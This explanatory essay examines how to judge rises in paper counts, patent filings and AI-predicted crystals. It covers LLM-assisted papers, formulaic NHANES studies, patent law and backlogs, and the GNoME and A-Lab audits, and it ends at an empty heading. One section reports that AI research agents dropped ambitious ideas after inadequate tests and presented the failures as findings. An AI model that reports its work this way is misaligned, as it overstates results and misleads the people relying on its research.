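More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a language model, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in referees' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. The referees' scores are an important check because publication within 18 months at most is a crude measure of quality, by which a good paper at a slow journal counts as a failure.

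The researchers describe the result as an influx of papers that are complex in language but weak in substance. The regressions show only that, among LLM-assisted papers, those with more complex language tend to be weaker. They don't show whether the average LLM-assisted paper is worse than the average paper written without an LLM. But they do show a problem for editors. An editor with 200 papers to sort could once learn a little from how well each was written, but for LLM-assisted papers, judging by the writing now favours the weaker ones.

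### Scientists who use AI in their research

Hao, Xu and colleagues studied far more papers but asked a different question in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). *Nature* published their study in 2026. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which of 41.3 million papers used AI as a research method. The papers dated from 1980 to 2025 and covered biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The model agreed well with human experts, with an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1 (the score balances missed papers against false alarms). It found 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 percent of the total.

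Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't. Most of the period predates language models, so these differences don't measure the effect of ChatGPT. The most common methods in the data include support vector machines, principal component analysis and convolutional neural networks, which analyse data rather than draft manuscripts.

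The threefold difference is also between two groups of people who differ for reasons unrelated to the effects of AI. In the career analysis, at least, a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing a single AI-assisted paper. Suppose every paper had the same 0.75 percent chance of using AI, regardless of who wrote it. An author of three papers would have about a 2 percent chance of being counted as an "AI scientist", and an author of thirty papers about a 20 percent chance. Prolific scientists would therefore be overrepresented in the AI group even if AI made nobody more productive. Well-funded laboratories with large datasets also have more reason to use AI and more means to publish.

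Hao and colleagues tried to deal with this by looking at scientists with steady publication records and by comparing people whose early careers looked alike. The advantage held in both cases. They take this as a sign that AI contributes to the difference, though they say they can't fully establish cause. The true effect is probably above zero, but the evidence doesn't justify putting it at threefold. Kusumegi and colleagues, who compared authors' output with their own earlier output, found gains of 36 to 60 percent, though for a different kind of AI.

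Hao and colleagues measured the breadth of science by turning each paper's text into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then drew equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers and measured how wide a region each batch covered. The AI batches covered 4.63 percent less. The contraction appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of some 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues liken this pattern to a star, in which many papers cite one famous result and few cite each other. They attribute it to AI users concentrating in areas that already have plenty of data.

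The 4.63 percent is a difference between two sets of papers, one of which makes up less than 1 percent of the literature, so it can hardly have changed the spread of topics in science as a whole yet. People often retell it as a narrowing of science since AI arrived, and the paper's abstract suggests this reading. Part of the difference might even come from wording, since a text model will rate papers that all mention neural networks as similar whatever they are about.

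Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting a language model, authors were 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, and they cited work that was about 0.4 years younger and slightly less famous. This does not contradict the earlier finding, which concerns what authors choose to study rather than what they read. The same person could cite more widely while working on the same popular problem as everyone else.

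Castellacci and colleagues find that two measures of research productivity, papers per researcher and citation share, rise with AI use, while novelty, disruption and breakthroughs don't. They are right that the measures have diverged. But the studies they cite for the measures that didn't rise date from 2011 to 2023 and provide very little evidence about generative AI. The evidence so far shows that AI users publish more, but it is unclear whether they discover more.

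### Papers written to a formula

The clearest case of inflation comes from medicine. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines a sample of Americans and puts the results online for anyone to use. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers that used NHANES data to report an association between one predictor, such as a blood measurement, and one disease. They found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in just over the first nine months of 2024. The papers generally did not correct for the number of associations that could be tested, and many used only some of the survey's years or participants without giving a good reason.

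This produces false findings in the same way as Ioannidis's search through gene variants. With 500 predictors and 40 diseases, there are 20,000 possible papers, and about 1,000 of them would pass the 0.05 threshold even if none of the associations were real. Suchak and colleagues couldn't prove that AI wrote the papers, and paper mills, which sell authorship, were using templates before ChatGPT. But the survey had been public all along and the surge came only after 2021, so the availability of the data alone can't explain the surge.

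A surge like this barely changes the world total, of which 190 papers are a tiny share. It matters to anyone who counts papers on a narrow topic, such as depression or diabetes, because a few hundred formulaic papers can make up most of that topic's growth.

Journals also receive these manuscripts, and their records have one advantage over a preprint server's because they include rejected papers. Gartenberg and colleagues (2026), who studied submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*, describe a crisis of incentives in peer review. An author who submits one more paper gains a chance of publication, while the referees do most of the work. But submission counts can include the same paper several times, because authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal. If journals accept half of what they receive and authors never give up, each paper is submitted twice on average.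 If acceptance drops to a quarter, each is submitted four times on average, and total submissions double even if authors write no more papers than before.

### Papers written entirely by AI agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how much a paper contributes when an AI agent does the whole project. They used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answers. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research question from each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing time and web access. The human researchers then graded the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission.

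They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from ideas much like the authors' own. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked, and then presented the negative results as findings. One reviewer complained that the agent had tried a few signals, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work. AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

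Either paper would have raised a count by one. Both had literature reviews, working code and reproducible results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or faked anything. The original authors thought a few minor results were interesting, but the papers contained almost nothing new.

This is a sample of two. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. The standard was also high, since most human preprints would not get into NeurIPS either, and the human authors had taken months. We can conclude that these agents could not do top-level research in a week, but not how their papers compare with an ordinary preprint.

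Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, got a more favourable result in other fields. They told groups of agents to make progress in areas such as optimization theory and supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written more than the two researchers expected they could review in months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. However, they chose the topics and checked the work themselves, and they don't yet know how much of it is new. Theory may also suit agents better than experiments do, since some of the results came with proofs that a computer could check.

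Developers sometimes offer an accepted paper as proof that their system can do research. Kirgis and colleagues explain why this is weak evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10 percent chance of getting in, a developer who submits twenty of them has an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance. Readers therefore need to know how many papers the developer submitted.

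### Innocent explanations

The extra papers are not necessarily mostly junk. Part of the rise has ordinary causes, such as more researchers and more of them posting preprints. arXiv doubled between 2016 and 2024 largely without AI. But the number of researchers doesn't double in two years, so these causes can explain the old trend of about 10 percent a year much better than the recent excess over it.

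Growth in AI as a subject explains another part of the rise. The Insider reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years, while submissions to the other sections doubled. A paper about AI isn't necessarily written by AI, and a field that attracts a lot of money and students produces more papers whatever tools people use. Still, the doubling in the other sections is a large increase.

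Lower language barriers are probably the most welcome cause of a rise in the number of papers. A chemist who reads English well but writes it slowly may have good results that never reached an international audience. If a language model helps her publish them, readers gain real findings. Once she has cleared this backlog, her output will again depend on how fast she can do chemistry, so a rise from this source should level off after a few years.

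AI also saves many researchers time, even after they check its output. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output, and the other 54 percent spent a quarter or less.

An author who works the same hours with the same care must cut the time each paper takes by 27 percent to publish 36 percent more papers, and by 47 percent to publish 89 percent more. The smaller cut seems possible for someone who used to spend months on drafting. It is hard to believe that the models of 2023 and early 2024, which helped mostly with writing, made the larger cut possible unless writing took up about half of the work. So at the upper end, some of the measured gain probably comes from thinner papers, from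 researchers being listed as authors on more papers, or from the problem with adoption dates.

### Checks to run on a paper count

Most of these checks need only public data, and it makes sense to begin with the cheap ones.

1. Find out whether the count covers papers submitted, posted or published, and whether it dates each paper by its first version. If the source doesn't make this clear, look for the same figure on the server's or journal's own pages.
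2. List the rule changes during the period, and note which way each would push the count.
3. Compare whole years, or at least the same months of several years, and subtract the growth that the earlier trend would have produced anyway. For September 2026 on arXiv, that leaves about 15,700 papers to explain rather than 40,363.
4. Count distinct authors as well as papers. If both doubled, more people are writing. If only papers doubled, the same people are writing more, and it's worth checking whether a small group accounts for most of the rise.
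5. Split the count by field and by type of paper. Set aside research on AI itself, reviews, and any set of papers whose titles differ only in the name of a variable and a disease.
6. Follow a fixed group of papers forward. Take everything posted in one month and see what share appears in a peer-reviewed journal within two years, then do the same for a month before 2023. A falling share is a warning sign but not proof, because journals with a fixed number of pages have to reject more when more arrives.
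7. If the claim concerns AI users, ask whether the study compared them with other people or with their own past, and how it decided who was a user.

A count that passes all seven checks still measures only output, so someone also has to audit a sample of the papers to estimate how many are sound and new (the deflated count). arXiv received 1.96 times as many submissions in September 2026 as in September 2024. If 60 percent of the 2024 submissions were sound and new, at least 31 percent of the 2026 submissions would have to be for the number of findings to have grown.

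An audit could test that with a modest sample. A hundred papers from each year would usually be enough to detect a fall from 80 to 60 percent. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent would take about 290 from each year. Kirgis and colleagues found that an expert needs days to grade a paper in depth. At two days each, 580 papers would take one person about five years. That is a lot of work for a journalist or a hiring committee, but very little for a funding agency that plans to spend money based on the count.

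The auditors should not know which year a paper comes from, but this is harder to arrange now because a polished abstract could give away the year. It could also bias a tired reader in the paper's favor. Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025), in *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, ask whether papers from before and after generative AI are still comparable, since AI may change the words, references and authorship that people use to measure science. Auditors would do better to assess the data, the methods and the central claim first, and read the prose last.

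## Judging a rise in the number of patents

Auditing a few hundred papers would take one person years, but patent offices employ thousands of examiners to compare inventions with earlier work before granting patents. A count of granted patents should therefore be harder to inflate than a count of papers. But most headlines report applications, which examiners may not have looked at yet. The United Nations agency for intellectual property, WIPO (2026), announced a record 3.9 million applications for 2025, 6 percent more than in 2024.

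### What each count measures

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years. Some countries also offer a provisional application, which nobody examines and which reserves a filing date for 12 months while the applicant decides whether to file a full application. The patent counts that people quote come from different stages of the patent process.

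| Count | What an item has passed | What can raise the count without more invention |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional applications | A small fee | Cheap drafting |
| Standard applications | Filing fees and a check of the paperwork | Cheap drafting, subsidies, splitting one invention into several |
| Grants | An examiner's comparison with earlier work | Faster or laxer examination, a push to clear old cases |
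| International families | The owner's decision to pay in at least two countries | Subsidies for filing abroad |
| Renewals | The owner's decision to keep paying | Lower fees, patents held only to block rivals |
| Licences | Another party's decision to pay | Selling patents in bundles, settling lawsuits |
| Citations by later patents | A later applicant's or examiner's view that the patent is relevant | More patents, longer reference lists |

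A patent family is the set of applications, often in several countries, that cover one invention. Counting families avoids counting the same invention repeatedly, but it doesn't remove weak inventions. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* reports that published families about generative AI doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. Only about 9 percent of the 2025 families had been published in two or more jurisdictions. Some of the rest will be published in a second jurisdiction later, since owners often file at home first, but Chinese applicants mostly file only at home. The figures cover patents about generative AI and don't measure how many of them AI helped to write.

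Licences are probably the best evidence that someone other than the owner values an invention, but most are confidential. Renewals are public, but in the United States the first renewal fee isn't due until three and a half years after the grant, so owners won't have to decide whether to renew most patents applied for in 2025 until about 2031.

### The legal tests, and what they leave out

Examiners apply three main tests. An invention is novel if nobody had made the same thing public before the filing date. It is non-obvious (in Europe, has an "inventive step") if it would not have been obvious to a person skilled in the field. Enablement requires the application to describe the invention fully enough for such a person to make it work.

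These tests don't measure importance, and examiners judge enablement from the written application, without testing the invention. American applicants may include "prophetic examples", which describe experiments that nobody has run, as long as they don't present them as real results. A granted patent therefore doesn't confirm that the invention works. To get a deflated count of patents, an auditor would have to repeat the search for earlier work on a random sample, and someone would have to try to build the inventions.

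Still, examination makes grants harder to inflate than applications, because each grant takes an examiner's time. Fees also help somewhat. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) lists Japan's examination fee as 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim, so an application with ten claims costs 178,000 yen to examine, or roughly a thousand dollars.

Drafting an application also takes skilled work, which many applicants pay an attorney to do. If AI does most of the drafting, that expense shrinks, and discouraging weak applications depends more on the fee.

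### What AI makes cheap

A language model can turn a list of components into a plausible patent claim, the sentence that defines what the patent's owner may forbid others to do. It can also write many variations of a claim. For example, a device with five parts, each of which could be made from any of four materials, has 1,024 versions, and a company could apply for patents on many of them to surround one real invention.

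It is less clear whether such applications would survive examination. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (2025) compared 80 patents written by people with 80 written by two AI drafting tools. The human texts mostly had surface errors such as typos, while the AI texts had more structural defects, such as drawings that didn't match the description. Those defects are fixable, and the comparison did not test legal validity. A more serious problem, raised in a legal commentary on Mondaq, is that a model may add technical content the inventor never supplied. The Australian patent attorney Mark Summerfield points out in Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025) that applicants can't later add detail to a thin description without losing their filing date.

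Provisional applications avoid all of this for a year. Villasenor (2024) examines how AI encourages applicants to file many of them at once, and considers changing the fees or limiting how many provisional applications a later application can rely on.

AI can also reduce the number of patents. Anything public before the filing date is "prior art", and it can defeat an application even if its publisher never wanted a patent. In 2016 the artist Alexander Reben started All Prior Art, a project that recombined text from existing patents and published the results to try to block future patents. Most of that text was nonsense, and a publication generally defeats a claim of novelty only if it would enable a skilled reader to make the invention. Modern models write much more coherent descriptions. If examiners accept mass-published text as prior art, grants could fall with no change in how much people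 invent. If examiners can't search it all, they may grant patents on things already described.

### Where filings have grown

The 6 percent rise that WIPO reported amounts to 224,000 applications, about 113,000 of them from China, according to WAM's *Global patent applications hit record high in 2025* (2026). Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) reports that applications from India rose 37.5 percent to 105,163, an increase of nearly 29,000. TRT Haber's *Dünya Fikri Mülkiyet Örgütü* (2026) links India's growth partly to lower fees for start-ups, universities and individuals, so part of that rise has an explanation other than AI.

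Growth was much slower where filing costs more. International applications, which let applicants seek patents in many countries through one filing, rose only 0.7 percent to about 275,900, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026*. Applicants can wait a year after a first filing before they file internationally, so part of any surge in 2025 would appear only in 2026. Saiganak's *EPO Technology Dashboard 2025 Released; Japan Ranks 4th* reports that applications to the European Patent Office (EPO) rose 1.4 percent and passed 200,000 for the first time.

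Squires (2026), the director of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), reported 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, up 2 percent. Two other figures are easy to confuse with this one. Xinhua's figure of 489,766 covers applications by American applicants anywhere in the world. WIPO's *Patents highlights* gives 603,194 for the USPTO in 2024, but that figure probably includes requests to continue examining old applications, so comparing it with Squires's would wrongly suggest a sharp fall.

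Australia has the strongest sign of an AI effect. IP Australia's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026) reports that provisional applications rose 58.1 percent in 2025, from 4,343 to 6,867, and that the share filed without an attorney rose from 27 to 52 percent. In the first ten months of 2025, Summerfield counted 2,563 self-filed applications, up from 993 a year earlier, while filings through attorneys fell from 2,456 to 2,416. One person filed 48. But standard applications fell 0.5 percent over the year and grants rose 1.4 percent, according to IP Australia's *Chapter 2*.

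Summerfield can think of no plausible cause except generative AI, and IP Australia calls the pattern consistent with AI tools, but neither measured how many applicants used them. In 2017, Summerfield found that more than 90 percent of self-filed provisional applications led to nothing further. If a larger share of the 2025 applications go further, AI may have helped real inventors who couldn't afford an attorney. The 12-month deadlines for those applications all pass by the end of 2026, so IP Australia could soon check.

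No known study isolates AI's share of the growth in patents, in Australia or worldwide. A well-known paper reported that using AI led to more patents, but its author's university has disavowed it. Applicants generally don't have to say whether AI wrote the text, and most applications stay secret for 18 months. A single company can also distort the totals. SoftBank had 2,985 generative-AI patent families, nearly all filed in 2023, and they account for most of Japan's rise from 398 such families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025. Summerfield relays a report that AI probably helped SoftBank file so many, while WIPO links the filings to the company's change of strategy.

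### Backlogs and the grant count

The number of patents granted depends on how many applications examiners can check, as well as on how many are filed. In 2023, the average wait for a final decision was 14.0 months in Japan, 24.8 in the United States and 24.9 in Europe, according to *特許庁の最近の取組について*, a set of slides by a Japan Patent Office official (安田, 2025). Grants in 2025 are therefore a poor measure of applications filed that year.

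The USPTO's backlog of applications awaiting a first decision fell from about 838,000 in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026, according to *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. But the average wait for a final decision grew by 11 percent. Some of the work may have moved to a later stage, since Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* attributes a surge in requests for continued examination partly to the office's progress on new applications.

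To reduce the backlog, the USPTO requires examiners to review more applications, gives them less training and has expanded its use of AI search tools. Examiners and others told GAO that the first two changes could lower the quality of examination. The examiners' union has an interest in saying so, but if examination does become less careful, the number of patents granted could rise without any increase in invention. GAO also found that 7.6 percent of examiners left in fiscal 2025, compared with 2.9 percent in 2020.

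### China's paid-for patents

Patent counts can rise because governments reward patenting, as happened in China. From 1999, local governments there refunded application fees, and many paid bonuses for patents. Dang and Motohashi (2015), in *Patent statistics*, estimated that these subsidies raised patent counts by more than 30 percent. The counts still tracked companies' research spending, so they remained informative, but the whole rise could not be read as growth in invention.

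In 2021 China's patent office, CNIPA, told local governments to stop subsidising patent applications by June and to phase out subsidies for granted patents by 2025. Applications for invention patents, the kind that get a full examination, kept growing and were approaching two million a year by 2024. Companies may have had more inventions to protect, but they also still had a financial reason to file, because patents helped them qualify for a lower tax rate as high-tech enterprises.

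China's patent grants fell in 2025. National Law Review's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026) gives about 972,000 invention patents, down 7 percent, and 1,461,000 utility models, down 27 percent. Utility models are shorter-lived rights for smaller improvements, and China long granted them without a full examination. National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026) suggests that the fall came from a crackdown on "irregular" applications, which made up roughly 10 percent of filings, and from new examination rules for utility models. The last patent subsidies were due to end at about the same time, so these figures can't separate the effects of stricter checks and lost subsidies.

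China has since promoted a different count. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reports that 2.29 million of the country's more than 5 million valid invention patents are "high-value". CNIPA's definition includes patents in favoured industries and patents kept for over ten years. Of these two criteria, only the second is a real test of value, and applicants can word their patents to fit a favoured industry.

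Patent subsidies and bonuses are an imperfect parallel to AI. Subsidies and AI drafting tools both make applications cheaper, but a bonus can make even a worthless patent profitable. AI alone can't do that, though it makes existing bonuses easier to collect.

### Who counts as the inventor

American and European law both require a human inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that an AI system can't be one. Under the USPTO's guidance of February 2024, a person had to have contributed significantly to each claim. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025, but older articles such as *Robot Inventors, Robot Patents, Robot Examiners, and Robot Patent Prosecutors* mention it. The replacement guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires that a person conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete,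 working invention.

The EPO's board of appeal reached a similar result in 2021 (case J 8/20), when it refused an application that named a machine as the inventor. But the EPO doesn't check whether the named person really is the inventor. National courts can take up that question later.

In practice these rules mostly exclude applications that openly name a machine as the inventor, though in principle they keep all inventions with no human inventor out of the count. Someone who asks a model for 500 compounds and names themselves as the inventor may still be granted a patent, although an American court could later invalidate it because no person conceived the invention. We therefore can't tell from the count how many inventions came from machines.

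### One surge, three results

Suppose a patent office receives 10,000 applications a year and grants 6,000 patents, and owners keep 3,000 of those in force for ten years. Applicants then use AI to file another 10,000 applications for minor variants, while the original 10,000 are as good as before. Careful examiners would grant 20 percent of the variants, and owners would keep 10 percent of those patents in force for ten years.

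| Response to the surge | Applications | Grants | Kept for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 10,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| The office hires enough examiners to check everything carefully | 20,000 | 8,000 | 3,200 |
| The office still decides only 10,000 cases, half of them variants | 20,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Examiners rush and grant half of the variants | 20,000 | 11,000 | 3,500 |

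Applications double in every scenario, while grants fall by a third or rise by as much as 83 percent, depending entirely on the patent office. Renewals are the most accurate measure when the office can decide every application, but they fall by almost half when it can't, because good applications are still waiting for a decision.

A useful measure is the number of renewals divided by the number of applications decided. That share starts at 30 percent and drops to 16 percent with careful examination, whether or not there is a queue, and to 17.5 percent with rushed examination. The drop shows that the average application has become weaker, but the number of good ones may not have fallen, so the reader also needs the totals and the size of the backlog. Few people can wait ten years for these figures. An earlier sign is the share of one year's first applications that owners also file abroad,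 since they normally have to decide within 12 months.

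## Judging claims of new crystals and materials

New crystals are usually counted from calculations, without anyone having to make them, just as patent examiners judge inventions from written descriptions, without anyone having to build them. The largest count comes from GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a system that Google DeepMind announced in November 2023. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) reported 2.2 million new crystals, described 380,000 as the most stable, and called the whole set "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

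### How GNoME works

GNoME searches for inorganic crystals, which are used in batteries, solar panels and computer chips. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of crystals that laboratories have measured, has about 200,000 entries. The GNoME paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), counts 20,000 of these as stable. Computer searches before GNoME had raised the number of stable crystals to 48,000.

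In claims of new materials, a compound is called "stable" if no mixture of other compounds with the same atoms has a lower energy. On a graph of energy against composition, the stable compounds form the lower edge, which materials scientists call the convex hull. A compound above the hull may still last a very long time, as diamond does, but it tends to be harder to make.

GNoME generates candidate crystals in two ways. One swaps some or all of the atoms of one element in known crystals for atoms of another, and produced more than a billion candidates over the project. The other starts from chemical formulas and tries 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising one. A neural network estimates the energy of each candidate, and GNoME discards those that look unstable. Density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons, then gives a slower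 but more accurate energy for the rest. GNoME compares that energy with those of competing compounds and adds the result to the network's training data for the next round.

Over the six rounds that Merchant and colleagues ran, the share of the network's selected structures that DFT confirmed rose from less than 6 percent to more than 80 percent. When the network was given only a formula, the rate rose from under 3 percent to 33 percent. These gains are large, but they measure how well a network predicts the result of a calculation. When Merchant and colleagues repeated some of the work with a more accurate form of DFT, about 84 percent of the two- and three-element crystals still counted as stable, compared with about 90 percent for an older database.

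That database is the Materials Project, an open collection of calculated crystals. Berkeley Lab (2023), which runs it, reports that the project supplied the data and workflows for training GNoME and would add the 380,000 crystals that GNoME predicted to be stable.

### From 2.2 million to 381,000

Suppose a database lists only the pure elements A and B, each with an energy of zero. A program proposes three compounds: AB with an energy of −1 per atom, A3B with −0.3 and AB3 with −0.2. All three have lower energy than the pure elements, so the program can report three new stable compounds. However, a mixture of AB and pure A with the same overall composition as A3B has an energy of −0.5 per atom, so A3B should decompose into that mixture. AB3 should likewise decompose into AB and pure B, which leaves AB as the only stable compound of the three.

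All 2.2 million of GNoME's structures were stable when compared with the older databases, but only 381,000, or 17 percent, remained stable once they were compared with one another too. They also displaced at least 5,000 crystals that the older databases had listed as stable. Merchant and colleagues expect later discoveries to displace some of GNoME's crystals in turn, so a count of stable crystals should include the date it was made.

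Merchant and Cubuk don't explain how they arrived at 800 years, but a simple division gives almost the same figure. They write that computer searches had found 28,000 materials over the previous decade, or 2,800 a year. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years. However, those 28,000 materials were on the convex hull, and most of the 2.2 million are not on the new one. Finding the 381,000 that are on it would take 136 years. Both figures estimate the time needed for computer prediction at the earlier pace, not the time laboratories would need to make the crystals. New Atlas applied the 800-year figure to the whole field in its headline, *Deepmind AI tool catapults materials science 800 years into the future*.

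### Cheetham and Seshadri's audit

Cheetham and Seshadri, both experimental chemists, assessed the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024). They argue that a predicted material should be credible, novel and useful. It is credible if a laboratory could make it, novel if it is more than a trivial extension of a known compound, and useful if there is some evidence that it does something people want. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three tests.

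They read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in a public showcase, calculated symmetry statistics for the full list (384,870 entries by then), and examined ten randomly chosen entries from it.

Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection to the credibility of GNoME's list is that it can present a disordered crystal as a new, ordered compound. Some elements, particularly the rare earths, are so alike that they can take each other's places in a crystal. At furnace temperatures, entropy favours disorder, and the atoms end up scattered at random over the same positions. GNoME's DFT calculations ignore entropy because they describe a crystal at absolute zero, and they use a small repeating block in which each position holds one kind of atom. One entry, for example, puts terbium in one position and samarium in another, so it looks like a new compound. Cheetham and Seshadri are virtually certain that the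 two would mix at random in practice, which would give the same structure as a lanthanum compound that chemists described in 1960.

A program that predicts crystals can fill a list with near-duplicates. Cheetham and Seshadri treat 14 rare earths and yttrium as having very similar chemistry. Those 15 elements make 105 pairs, so a program that puts each pair into the same ordered structure adds 105 entries, which a chemist might consider one family of mixtures. A search for identical entries won't find these near-duplicates because each has a different formula.

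Symmetry statistics suggest that the problem is widespread. Artificial ordering lowers a crystal's symmetry because it puts different atoms in otherwise equivalent positions. Crystallographers sort crystals by symmetry into 230 space groups. The two most common groups in the ICSD contain about 16 percent of its structures but only about 2 percent of GNoME's. The four most common groups in GNoME's list, which contain about a third of its structures, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the ICSD's 24 most common groups lacks one, and it contains 1 percent of the ICSD's structures.

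This is the strongest part of the audit because it covers every entry and doesn't depend on two chemists' judgment of what is new. The difference is very large and is the kind that artificial ordering would produce, although new crystals don't have to resemble old ones and the ICSD reflects what chemists chose to make.

The audit also found 18,138 entries with scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, actinium and protactinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of the actinium isotope that researchers use, so nobody will build anything from an actinium crystal. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, the two groups make up 11 percent of the list.

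For all ten random entries, Cheetham and Seshadri found a known compound with essentially the same structure. One entry, Hf4Ir8N4NbZr11, contains hafnium and zirconium, which are almost interchangeable, and niobium, which would probably share their positions. If all three count as one element, the formula reduces to Zr4Ir2N, a compound that chemists described in 1967. Ten entries are a small sample, though. Even with matches for all ten, about a quarter of the list, or 100,000 entries, could have no such match.

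A compound with a known relative can still be new and valuable. Cheetham and Seshadri reject counting every variation as a discovery, but they also say that entirely new structure types are rare and that most breakthroughs in materials came from exploring known compounds. They find GNoME's overall compositions credible and its approach sound. 404 Media quoted their remark that they had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds", but in the original sentence they add that they expect there are some.

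Cheetham and Seshadri call GNoME's output a list of proposed compounds, because a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful. Merchant and colleagues report 528 promising lithium conductors, 25 times as many as an earlier study found. These could be used in solid batteries, but Cheetham and Seshadri object that the examples contain ingredients such as tellurium or iodine, which let lithium move easily but usually break down at the voltages a battery needs.

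### DeepMind's defence

DeepMind's best evidence for GNoME's predictions is that 736 of its structures match crystals that other laboratories made independently. GNoME's candidates came from 2021 versions of databases, so crystals that appeared later could test them. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, report that DeepMind's researchers view these later discoveries as a success for their predictions. Leeman and colleagues agree, although they severely criticize such work in other respects.

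The matches between GNoME's predictions and crystals made in laboratories are good evidence that the predictions are credible, because DeepMind didn't control the experiments. But they don't give a success rate, since nobody knows how many of the other predicted crystals laboratories would fail to make. They also can't show that GNoME sped anything up, because the laboratories made the matching crystals without its help.

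Unlike their first comparison, Merchant and colleagues' second has a denominator, the 3,182 compositions added to the Materials Project after their snapshot of it. GNoME's database contained 2,202 of these, and the structure matched in 91 percent of those 2,202. However, the Materials Project contains predicted as well as measured crystals, so the comparison may partly test one calculation against another.

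### The A-Lab

*Nature* published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) on the same day as the GNoME paper. Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley Lab, had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Merchant and Cubuk cited this as a sign that laboratories could quickly make the new materials.

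For each target, the A-Lab's software, trained on about 33,000 published procedures, proposes up to five recipes. Robots weigh, mix and heat the powders and then take an X-ray pattern of the product. The pattern depends on how the atoms are arranged, so the software can use it to estimate which compounds the powder contains. If the target makes up half of the product or less, the software tries another recipe. In all, the A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and 30 percent produced their target.

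Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence about GNoME. Szymanski and colleagues took their targets from an October 2022 version of the Materials Project and used DeepMind's data only to cross-check the targets' stability. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, then cut 432 candidates to the 146 that should survive in air, and finally to those with readily available ingredients. Merchant and Cubuk co-authored both the GNoME and A-Lab papers, so the A-Lab paper doesn't count as independent use of GNoME's predictions.

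Leeman and colleagues at Princeton and University College London re-examined 43 A-Lab products, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was a new material. In their view, the lab had correctly made three of its targets, or 5 percent, and other researchers had already reported all three. One of the three occurs in nature as the mineral crocobelonite.

Their most common objection again concerns the order of the atoms, and it applies to 24 of the 36 products that they list as full successes. In these cases the target is an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the X-ray pattern shows that the A-Lab made the ordered one. Five of the products were probably known relatives of Naples yellow, a lead pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. In 18 cases the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern so poorly that the fit proved nothing. In eight,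 Szymanski and colleagues fitted a different structure from the one they had predicted.

Leeman and colleagues had to recover the X-ray data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their interpretations are final. But they didn't need to identify every powder. Anyone who claims a new material has to show that it explains the X-ray pattern better than known materials do, and the A-Lab paper didn't show this.

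### The correction

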